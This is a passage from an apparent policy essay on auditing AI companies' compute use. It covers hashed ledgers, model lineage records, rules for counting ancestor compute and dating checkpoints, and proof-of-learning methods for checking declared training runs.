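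Anthropic has used its own models for a similar job. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. One instance of Claude investigated how far AI was doing each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the result. This suggests that AI could sort a ledger at the necessary scale. An auditor would still want to re-sort a sample with a different model, because a company's own classifier might repeat the same mistake in the company's favour thousands of times.

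### What the company publishes

Larsen and Dean imagine a disclosure every two weeks. Their example, for a company that is not holding back, looks like this:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the text later feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
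| Idle | 7% |

They describe the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the two are separate.

Alongside the split, the company would explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If the draws are independent, a project with 10% of that computing has a 96% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰), and a project with 1% has a 26% chance. A 1% project that ran all year would almost certainly appear in at least one of the year's 26 disclosures. Splitting mislabelled work into many small projects would not help the company much, because if a tenth of the non-capabilities computing is mislabelled, about three of the 30 descriptions will still come from that tenth.

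Shares alone can't show growth, so for a chained limit the auditor also needs the hours behind them. The public may not need the hours. Lifland argues that records verified by auditors are essential, while public disclosure is desirable but less necessary. Withholding the hours from the public would let a company keep its totals from competitors.

Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind, though nothing as complete. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, names the allocation of computing as one of three measures the public should be able to follow. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic's own figures cover 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated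 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing for AI research and development and AI-driven research took about 12%, though press reports disagree about the second figure. The two shares could overlap, because an AI agent can do safety research.

The 6% is close to the 5.9% in Larsen and Dean's example, where other research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research. But the categories are not identical, since Larsen and Dean would move any safety work that also improves capabilities into the larger group. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of overall effort on safety.

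An auditor could not calculate a growth rate from one week of percentages. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing covers a longer period. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing breaks down a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of the money going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Because these figures are in dollars, a rise in the price of a chip-hour would look like growth in computing. But a securities filing carries legal liability for false statements, which Larsen and Dean want for their proposed disclosures. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or a dedicated regulation. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor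 measures like these, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

### Making later changes visible

Under a chained limit, a company has a reason to later raise the figures in last year's ledger. To prevent this, it can give a hash of the ledger to someone else before it knows which changes would help it.

Any later change to the ledger would give a different code, as with the checkpoints that annawang would have developers file. In a hash chain, the company uses a hash function, H, to calculate each code from the new entry together with the previous code:

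h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The last code therefore depends on every entry before it. A toy version, easy to follow by hand, starts with 123. For each entry, it multiplies the previous code by 37, adds the entry in thousands of hours, and keeps the last three digits. The four entries below are the three jobs from the June ledger, in H100-equivalents, and the idle time.

| Entry | Original hours (thousands) | Original code | Altered hours (thousands) | Altered code |
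|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | 150 | 701 | 180 | 731 |
| 2. Customers | 200 | 137 | 200 | 247 |
| 3. Internal use | 100 | 169 | 100 | 239 |
| 4. Idle | 54 | 307 | 24 | 867 |

At the end of the period, the company gives the last code, 307, to an outside party. A year later, it wants a larger base, so it raises the research entry from 150 to 180 and lowers the idle time entry from 54 to 24, which keeps the total at 504. With g = 1.5, this would raise the next ceiling on research from 225 to 270. But all four codes change, including those for the two entries the company left alone. The last code is now 867, so anyone who holds the 307 can see that somebody has altered the ledger.

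The toy code is easy to defeat. Entering 464 as the idle figure would bring the last code back to 307, though the hours would no longer add up. Real hash functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, prevent this because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code.

A chain has the drawback that checking one entry means recalculating everything after it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single top hash remains. With four entries:

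top = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that Entry 1 was in the ledger, the company shows the auditor that entry, h₂ and the combined code for Entries 3 and 4. The auditor recalculates the top hash and compares it with the one the company lodged. If the company has altered Entry 1, the two will not match. The auditor learns nothing about the other entries, provided the company added a random number to each one before hashing to stop anyone testing guesses about its contents. The proof also stays short as the ledger grows. A tree with a billion entries, about the number of agent decisions Anthropic analysed for August, needs only about 30 codes per proof.

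The company digitally signs the top hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it, so the company can't later disown the ledger. It could still sign a second version, so the date has to come from outside. The regulator or a timestamping service can countersign the hash with the time it arrived. Printing the hash in a newspaper also establishes a date. Surety, a company founded by the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times* in 1995. Unlike lodging the hash privately, publishing it also prevents the company from giving one hash to the regulator and another to its auditor.

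The more often the company lodges a hash of its ledger, the less time it has to edit entries undetected. If it lodges one only with its disclosure every two weeks, it has up to 14 days to rewrite an entry without leaving a trace. Since a hash reveals nothing useful about the ledger, the company could lodge one every hour.

All of this proves only that a record has not changed since the company lodged it, not that the record was true. If the engineer's research run had gone into the June ledger as idle time from the start, the hashes would have protected the false entry just as well, and a job that never entered the log has no hash at all. There is also little evidence of these methods in everyday use in AI development. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of practical controls on machine learning, including audit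 logs and records of where models and data came from. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings or over long periods.

### Record-keeping rules in finance

For decades, financial regulators have required records that resist alteration, and their rules cover matters a hash can't, such as who may correct an entry and how long it must be kept.

For years, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep electronic records on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, a firm may instead use a system with a complete audit trail. The system must record every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must be able to recreate the original.

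The second option, an audit trail, suits a compute ledger better because honest corrections will be common. Suppose a reviewer decides in August that a June job belongs under capabilities work. On unalterable storage, the company would have to add a separate correction and make sure that everyone read it with the original entry. With an audit trail, the auditor sees the current label, the old one, the time of the change and the reviewer's name. The auditor could then notice patterns, such as a run of changes in the same direction just before each disclosure. Hashing the trail would let an outsider check that the company had not deleted entries from it. The rule also requires a named executive or an outside firm to commit to supplying the records to regulators. For an AI company, that would make one identifiable person or firm responsible for producing the ledger on request.

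A separate SEC rule, Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X, requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for seven years after finishing an audit, including documents that conflict with their final conclusions. In a compute audit, those papers would include the disputed classifications, the conversion ratios and the reasons for accepting an idle figure. Seven years might be too short for a chained limit, because every later ceiling depends on the first year's figure. If the limit ran for ten years, the auditor could destroy the evidence for that figure while the company's allowance still depended on it. The retention period for compute papers could instead run from the last year whose ceiling depends on them. Keeping every transcript that long would take a lot of storage, but the company could keep the entries and hashes for the full period and the larger files for a shorter one.

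The Consolidated Audit Trail comes closest to a ledger that covers more than one company. The SEC ordered its creation with Rule 613 in 2012, two years after a sudden market crash that took regulators months to reconstruct. Under its design, brokers and exchanges report each step of a share order to a central database, from when a broker receives it through any routing, change or cancellation to the final trade. The reports carry timestamps from synchronised clocks and are due by the next morning. The database links them into a history for each order.

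When one firm passes an order to another, both report it. If the sender reports an order that nobody reports receiving, the link fails and the firms have to explain why. Larsen and Dean's links between jobs would give an AI company a similar history of its own work, but only within the company. To extend that history beyond the company, a cloud provider would report the chip-hours it supplied and the AI company those it received, under a shared identifier. In the June example, if the 200 newer chips were rented, the provider would report 67,200 hours, and the AI company would have to account for them as 60,000 hours of research and 7,200 of idle time. Such a system would be expensive, as the Consolidated Audit Trail has been. It would also add little where a company runs its own chips in its own buildings, because no second company would have a record of those hours.

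## Recording where each model came from

A compute ledger adds up chip-hours, but it can't show what a training job started from. A job of 60,000 chip-hours might have begun with random weights or with a checkpoint that took a hundred times as many chip-hours to train. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs a lineage record, which lists the parent models, data and training steps behind each model.

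### Models and datasets as a graph

A lineage record is easiest to picture as a graph in which each point is a checkpoint or a dataset, and each link is an operation that made one from another. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) say that each product in the build records of ordinary software has a single parent, so the graph is a simple tree, whereas AI models often have several parents. A distilled model descends from its teacher and from the dataset used for the distillation, and a merged model descends from every model merged into it. Cesarano and Monperrus would also record decisions as points in the graph, such as the test score a checkpoint must reach before release, because changing that score could change which checkpoint is released without changing any training run.

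What a link leaves behind in the child's weights depends on what passed along it.

| Link | What passes to the child | Trace in the child's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training or fine-tuning | The parent's weights, as a starting point | Usually strong, fading with long retraining |
| Merging | The weights of several models, averaged or combined | Strong, and anyone with the parents and the recipe can repeat the sum |
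| Conversion to a smaller number format | The parent's weights, rounded | Strong, for the same reason |
| Distillation | The teacher's outputs | No copied weights, though the child may behave like the teacher |
| Synthetic data | Text, often filtered and mixed with other text | No copied weights, and a fainter likeness |
| Grading by another model | Scores for the child's own attempts | Little or nothing |
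| Writing code or planning experiments | Nothing that enters training directly | None |

The links in the lower half of the table most need a written record, and they can account for a lot of computing. *It's All Training* (2026) describes four small models that the AI company Pleias and its university partners trained from random weights in a single stage, with no later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. These models have no parents if lineage is traced only through weights, but other models generated their training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. An adapted version of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, generated the questions, and a second model, trained on a frontier model's answers, generated the reasoning and replies.

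If a 12-billion-parameter model had written the whole corpus, the writing would have taken roughly 2 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^10) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than three times the computing needed to train the main model in the family, which has 594 million parameters and trained on about 157 billion tokens, for a total of 6 × (5.94 × 10^8) × (1.57 × 10^11) ≈ 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Each point in the graph has to be a checkpoint, not a product name, because names can mislead. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling R1, its stronger reasoning model, and that the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the training of R1. But DeepSeek also built R1 on V3, so a graph of product names would show each model as the other's parent. Recording checkpoints removes this loop,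 because an early V3 checkpoint led to the reasoning model, whose outputs then helped train the finished V3.

An auditor also has to follow links forwards, from a parent to everything made with it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list them all, because no software connected the dataset to its descendants. The auditor of a growth-rate limit would face the same task after finding that a company had understated the computing used for one base model, because the correction would apply to every model built on it.

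### What a lineage entry holds

The closest existing design comes from Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, who want developers to sign claims about how they trained each model. A training claim has six parts:

- the datasets, with their versions, hashes and sampling rules
- the training scripts, settings files and code versions
- the software environment
- the main training settings, including random seeds
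- the type of chip and its drivers
- the start and end times, with hashes of the log and the resulting files

The developer signs the claim and ties it to the hash of the finished checkpoint, so nobody can attach it to a different file. Before a model enters a trusted system for training or deployment, a software gate checks the evidence and admits, blocks or quarantines the model. Tan and colleagues designed this to keep out tampered models. Their paper presents a position and a plan for testing it, but no results.

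A growth audit would need more than the six parts, which give the type of chip but not the hours and include no dedicated part for parent models. The table adds the hours and the parent model, using the research job from the June ledger and supposing that it continued from Model A to make a Model B.

| Field | Example | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting checkpoint | Hash of Model B | Identifying the exact file |
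| Parents and their roles | Hash of Model A, starting weights; no teacher; no grader | Finding the ancestors' computing |
| Data | Hash of the web text; no synthetic data | Finding models that wrote training text |
| Code and settings | Version of the training script, random seeds | Checking which checkpoint the script loaded |
| Chips and software | Newer chip type, number format, drivers | Converting hours into FLOP |
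| Times | 2 June to 14 June | Dating the model |
| Ledger entries | Entry 1, 60,000 chip-hours | Tying the model to the company's total |

The last field allows a check in both directions. Every training job in the ledger should have a lineage entry, even if the run failed, and every lineage entry should have hours in the ledger. A checkpoint with no hours in the ledger was trained on chips the ledger doesn't cover or came from another company.

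Entries of "no teacher" and "no grader" matter because a blank field could also mean that nobody filled it in. Public statements about lineage are usually narrower. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) says that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch and "without distillation from third-party models", which rules out teachers from other companies but not Microsoft's own earlier models.

### One project's chain of manifests

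A Chinese project already keeps such records for its own use. In *SLAI T-Rex*, Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted DeepSeek's V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and similar planning problems. Their work has five stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and evaluation. As each stage finishes, the software writes a manifest, a small file that records the actual file paths, the main settings and the stage before it. One copy stays with the output and another goes to a central registry.

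The chain lets the team trace a test score back to the training that produced it. On one benchmark, fine-tuning alone raised the smaller V4 model's score from 34.3% to 48.7%. The same fine-tuning reached 59.4% when it started from the checkpoint with continued pretraining. If that parent checkpoint had been missing from the record, the extra 10.7 points would have appeared to come from the fine-tuning run.

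Each link in the chain also has a confidence level. The highest level applies when a stage reads the previous stage's manifest. A middle level, "path_match", applies when fine-tuning loaded its checkpoint from the same path where pretraining saved one. If there is too little evidence, the software marks the link as missing. An auditor could use the same scale but would want to replace path matching with hashes, because someone could put a different file at that path between the two stages.

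The record also has gaps that matter more for an audit than for the project. Language models helped write the project's training documents, but the metadata listed for each document covers only the problem generator, the prompt version and the results of checks, not the language model used. The chain begins with a checkpoint from DeepSeek, so tracing anything earlier depends on DeepSeek's records.

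Few developers keep even this much. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, built a tool that records training as a graph in an open format, with links such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy". They describe such records as underused because keeping them produces a lot of data and takes extra work, while the benefit often comes much later. A legal limit would change that, since a company without records could not show that it had complied.

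### Why nobody can rebuild the record later

An auditor can sometimes confirm where ordinary software came from without the original records. Rebuilding the program from the same source code with the same tools should produce exactly the same file, so a matching hash confirms its origin. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this check fails for trained models, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

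One cause is rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 after each addition. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of chips finish their parts of a sum in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences build up over millions of steps.

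A hash can therefore show that a checkpoint is the same file the company lodged last year, but rerunning the training can't show how the company made it and would take as much computing as the original. The main account of the training is the record the company kept at the time, so its timing matters a lot. *SLAI T-Rex* lets the team register old experiments from saved settings and checkpoints. That is sensible for a research group, but under a growth-rate limit, an entry that a company writes a year late is closer to a statement by an interested party. It should carry the date it was written and a lower confidence level.

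Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that auditors recompute the steps that repeat exactly, such as data preparation and format conversion, and rely on signed evidence only for the training itself. They also mention statistical comparison of reruns and secure hardware that produces verifiable records of what it ran, but neither exists yet at the scale of frontier training. Without such evidence, an auditor can still check the finished models for signs that the declared parents are wrong.

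### How much of an ancestor to count

Once the graph exists, the rule-maker has to decide how much of each ancestor's computing belongs to a new model. Write own(m) for the computing that went directly into model m. Its cumulative compute is then

K(m) = own(m) + Σ w(a) × own(a)

where the sum runs over every earlier model or dataset a in its history, and w(a) is the fraction of a's computing that the rule counts.

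The sum has to count each ancestor only once. Suppose a base model took 48 units of computing, and a company fine-tunes it in two ways, using 1 unit each time, and then merges the results. Adding the two parents' totals gives 49 + 49 = 98, but the actual total is only 48 + 1 + 1 = 50. Software that adds up parents' totals without checking for shared ancestors would count the base model twice.

**Setting w = 0** counts only the latest training run. *It's All Training* describes two models of the same size, trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents, neither of which could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions. A short second stage fixed that and added about 0.2% to the compute. If that stage counted as a separate model with no ancestors, its record would show about one five-hundredth of the true total. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group,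 for guidelines that leave out the training of a teacher model. They call this omission the "distillation loophole".

Casper and colleagues would count all the computing a developer uses on the way to the final system, including for teacher models, data preparation and discarded branches. They exempt free and openly available models and data, partly because the records for these are often poor and partly because anyone can already use them. Under that exemption, the total for *SLAI T-Rex* would not have to include DeepSeek's computing. A developer could abuse the exemption by publishing a half-finished base model and then building on it, so they suggest still counting anything the developer itself released within about six months before the new project began. A developer could still avoid this rule by waiting longer before starting the new project.

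Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind the group's database of AI models, includes a pretrained base model's compute in the total for a model built on it and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Keeping these figures separate would let an auditor recalculate the total if the rule for what to count changed.

**Counting the whole causal history.** Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes the widest rule. An output's "compute causal graph" contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used for its base model and any data preparation, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used for its teacher. The count continues back through each model's inputs and stops where a human made a significant change. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes phasing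 in the reporting, from quarterly good-faith estimates to totals with cryptographic proof.

The human cut-off has a large effect on the total. Aguirre does not count trial models that people discard on their own judgment. But if an AI agent runs a hundred trials and picks the best, its choice is a computation, so a literal reading of the rule would count the other 99 too. According to an estimate published by Manning, a technical press, developing a recipe for the later stages of training can take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few runs. The same research could add almost nothing to the total or make up most of it, depending on whether a person or an agent chose between the results. A cut-off by date, such as ignoring any data that provably existed before a certain day, would be easier for an auditor to apply.

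### Two descendants of one parent

Counting ancestors in full works for a limit on one model but causes problems when someone adds up the totals for several models. *Compress-Distill* (2026) gives figures for a small case. A teacher model answered 345,383 questions, using about 348 hours of H100 time, and two other models then shortened the correct solutions, using about 76 more. The resulting material was used in 55 training runs for smaller student models, which took 280.9 hours in all. The table makes the simplifying assumption that every student used all 424 hours of upstream work.

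| Rule | Average student (H100-hours) | Sum of all 55 students |
|---|---|---|
| Count no upstream work | 5.1 | 281 |
| Count it in full for each student | 429 | 23,601 |
| Give each student an equal share | 12.8 | 705 |

The project used 424 + 280.9 ≈ 705 hours. Full counting is sensible for one student, since none could have existed in that form without the upstream work, but adding up the students' totals gives a figure 33 times too high. The causal rule would also include the computing that trained the teacher and the other starting models, which is missing from all three rows.

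Under a chained limit, an inflated sum raises the next year's allowance, just as over-counted research does. Suppose a company trains a base model with 10 units in the first year and makes two descendants with 1 unit each in the second. Its ledger records a fall from 10 units to 2. Adding the descendants' cumulative totals instead gives 11 + 11 = 22, an apparent growth of 120% that would break a limit of g = 1.5. But if the auditor accepts 22 as the verified figure, the next year's ceiling is 33 units instead of 3. A company could prepare for a limit by making many descendants, each with little compute, in the year that sets its base.

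Dividing a base model's compute equally among its descendants gives the correct total, but each new descendant changes the shares. If a base model took 30 units of compute and has three descendants, each is assigned 10. When the company makes seven more, each is assigned 3, and last year's verified figures are out of date. The company could even make the extra seven just to lower each model's share. The problem is worse for public datasets. Pleias released its corpus for anyone to use, so the number of descendants may never be final.

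I think the cleanest solution is to keep two figures and never convert one into the other. A limit on a company's total compute should use the ledger, which counts each hour once, in the period when the company used it. A limit on the size of individual models should use each model's full cumulative compute, and nobody should add these figures together across models.

### Dating a model for a waiting period

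A waiting period uses the graph differently. The amounts matter less than the times on the links. If f(m) is the day model m finished and W is the length of the wait, then every link that leads from m to a later model must satisfy

start of link ≥ f(m) + W

The auditor can run this check over the whole graph and look only at the links that fail. The graph must include links to models that wrote code, planned experiments or graded answers, because the 2026 proposals restrict using a new model for research as well as training on its outputs. Much of that information would come from the ledger, which records the agents that started each job.

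The simplest rule for f(m) dates each checkpoint to the end of the last training step that changed its weights. The company then doesn't have to announce that a model is "finished", and it gains nothing by announcing this early or late. If it saves a checkpoint on day 30 of a 90-day run and must wait 60 days before using it, it may use that checkpoint on day 90, but it may not use the stronger one from day 90 until day 150.

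Conversion needs an exception because rounding a model's weights to a smaller number format gives the file a new hash without any training. The new file should keep its parent's date, and the auditor can confirm the conversion by repeating it.

Light retraining is harder to handle. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, has to wait 60 days before using it, until 30 April, and completes a short round of fine-tuning on 20 April. If the new checkpoint keeps its parent's date, the company can use it on 30 April, but this rule would let a company go on training throughout the wait and use the result as soon as it ends. If the checkpoint counts as new, the company has to wait until 19 June. That would penalize a company for repairing a safety fault, because every repair would restart the wait.

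European law has two rules for when a modified model counts as new, but neither fits a waiting period. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines on the AI Act, explains that a model never counts as new when its original developer continues to work on it. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. The guidelines date the start of a model's life from the beginning of its large pretraining run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Under a waiting period, the rule for original developers would let a company retrain one model for years without ever starting a new wait.

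The one-third line is too high for this purpose. For the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier examples, a company could add almost 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training before the model counted as new, which is more than the AI Act's threshold for an entire model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases of fine-tuning that quickly changed a model's abilities using far less than a third of the original computing. The 0.2% stage in the Pleias comparison is an even smaller example.

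A workable rule would probably combine a low limit on added computing with a capability test, and measure both from the last ancestor that completed its wait, as annawang proposes for capability. A checkpoint that stayed below both limits would keep its parent's date. For safety repairs that exceed the computing limit, the rule-maker could borrow from Casper and colleagues, who let developers exclude work that only reduces risk, provided they give a justification that an auditor can check. The company would file that justification with the lineage entry, and the capability test would still apply.

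## Testing whether the declared lineage is true

A lineage record is a company's own account of how it made a model. An auditor can test that account by repeating part of the declared training to see whether the result matches, and by looking for parent models the company left out.

Repeating the whole run is unworkable. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, reaches the same conclusion. Repeating a short stretch takes far less compute and gives rounding differences little time to build up.

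### Rerunning short stretches

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described an early version of this test, in which the developer hashes its checkpoints into a tree and the auditor recomputes some of the steps between them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a fuller protocol. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps, along with the settings and a list of the data in each batch. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data up to the next one, and accepts the stretch if

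distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W is the company's next checkpoint, W′ is the auditor's version of it, and δ is a tolerance for rounding.

The test works only if an honest rerun ends up much closer to the saved checkpoint than an unrelated model would. Jia and colleagues measured this on small image classifiers, using a scale on which two separately trained models are 1 apart. Repeating a single training step of one of them, ResNet-20, gave an error of 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps in one go gave 0.955, almost as far off as an unrelated model. With a checkpoint after roughly every pass through the data (390 steps), the error stayed well below 1. Many developers already save checkpoints that often, so the proof needed little extra storage.

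A frontier model would need a lot more. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes up 800 gigabytes, so 1,000 take up 800 terabytes. The total would be higher because the auditor also needs the running averages kept by the optimiser, the part of the software that decides each adjustment. The original run took 34 million chip-hours, so rerunning 1% of it would occupy 1,000 similar chips for two weeks.

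Jia and colleagues had the auditor rerun the stretches where the weights changed most. Other researchers later found ways to forge a proof that would pass. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, choose the stretches at random, and only after the company has lodged hashes of its checkpoints, so the company can't know in advance which ones to get right. If a fraction s of the stretches is fabricated and the auditor draws n of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

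1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The auditor needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of picking at least one fabricated part of the run if a tenth of it is fabricated, and 299 if a hundredth is. Nguyen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They also tried to detect cheating from statistics on each training step, without rerunning anything, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones.

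Each set of reruns took under 1.5 seconds at that size. The full method used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor also trained a reference model. Nobody would pay for that much compute at frontier scale, so an auditor would have to set the tolerance with less, such as by watching the company repeat a few stretches of training.

Random draws are a poor way to find a hidden parent model, because the record may be false at only one join, where one run continues from another. If one stretch in 1,000 is false, 30 draws have a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore always check the start of the record and every join.

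### Checking where a run began

Under proof-of-learning, a model that started from a parent also needs a proof for the parent, and so on back to random weights. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the chain. If the test wrongly rejects 1% of honest runs, an honest company with ten runs in its model's history has almost a 10% chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

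At the end of the chain, the auditor has to confirm that the starting weights were random. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the spread of the weights in each layer with the distribution the company says it drew them from. ResNet-20 failed the test after an average of seven training steps and the larger ResNet-50 after one, when the accuracy of both models was still barely above chance. A company would therefore struggle to pass off a trained parent model as a random start.

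It could still pick a convenient start that looks random. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent this by calculating the random seed from the data:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the company chooses so that it can do more than one training run on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and everything computed from it, so a company can't train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same training history.

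### Traces that data leaves in a checkpoint

Choi and colleagues call their method proof of training data. It relies on models briefly remembering what they have just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

A checkpoint's memorisation of a passage is its loss on held-out text minus its loss on the passage, so losses of 3.0 and 2.8 give a memorisation of 0.2. In experiments with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, this figure peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then faded. An auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint's memorisation is highest for the data that the company says came just before it.

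The auditor only has to run the model, which takes less compute than training it. Testing 1% of the data at each checkpoint would add about 1.3% to the compute used for the original run, not counting any reruns. Choi and colleagues tested models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that the effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

In one experiment, the researchers joined the first half of one GPT-2 training run to the second half of another and presented the result as a single history. The weights jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after it showed no memorisation of the data used before it. A company that named Model A as the parent when it had started from another model could leave the same two signs. It might smooth the jump by inserting invented checkpoints, but in a similar experiment such checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

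These methods require the company to give the auditor its data, code and weights, or at least let the auditor use them on a secure cluster. They also don't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains, so nobody can fix the data in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes partial reruns in one of six possible layers of verification, but lists detecting code and data designed to fool the reruns as an open research problem.

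### Making a rerun match exactly

A tolerance for rounding also gives a dishonest company some room to cheat. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that needs no tolerance, even when the company and the auditor use different types of chip. Both compute with extra digits and round after each layer of the network. This removes most differences, but values near a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one chip gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs diverge. So the company logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

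The auditor then repeats the whole run and compares hashes. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a hash for every step, 17 comparisons can find one bad step among 78,000. A judge could then settle the dispute by repeating only that step.

Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip when training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the company, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 log took up about 18 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

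The log would still be far too big for a frontier run. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the log took up about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would need 700 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. Almost all of the log would go unused, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a log by making every type of chip add numbers in the same order. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens this way and published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit. If Gensyn had used even one undeclared document in that step, the hashes would not match.

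This method is slower. On the same 48 chips, an optimised version of the training software ran about five times faster, or 6.7 times faster if Gensyn's figure includes the time spent on hashing. This matters for a compute ledger because the slower method uses several times the chip-hours for the same training. One auditor also can't replay all of the roughly 85,000 steps without a lot of computation. Gensyn's solution is to have many volunteers check a few steps each, but this would not suit a company that keeps its data and weights secret.

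### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a claim about its model is true without showing the model. The company first commits to its weights with a hash-like code that prevents it from swapping them later. It then proves that these weights satisfy certain equations.

This is practical only if checking a calculation takes much less computation than repeating it. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and Freivalds' algorithm can check the result without redoing the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, the auditor picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks that A × (B × r) equals C × r. Suppose the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the rows of B are (2, 0) and (1, 2), and the company says the rows of C are (4, 4) and (10, 8). With r = (1, 2), both sides equal (12, 26). If the company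 had put a 5 in the top left corner of C, the right side would be (13, 26), and the auditor would know that C was wrong. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this check takes over 5,000 times fewer multiplications than computing A × B again.

Rounding is a problem here too, because the two sides of the check add numbers in different orders, so an honestly computed result can fail. Earlier systems avoided this by converting the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did.

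Cryptographic proofs of training also remain slow or limited to small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL can prove a training update in under a second for a network of 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues cite another system that took 22 minutes per update for a network of that size, while their own method took six seconds.

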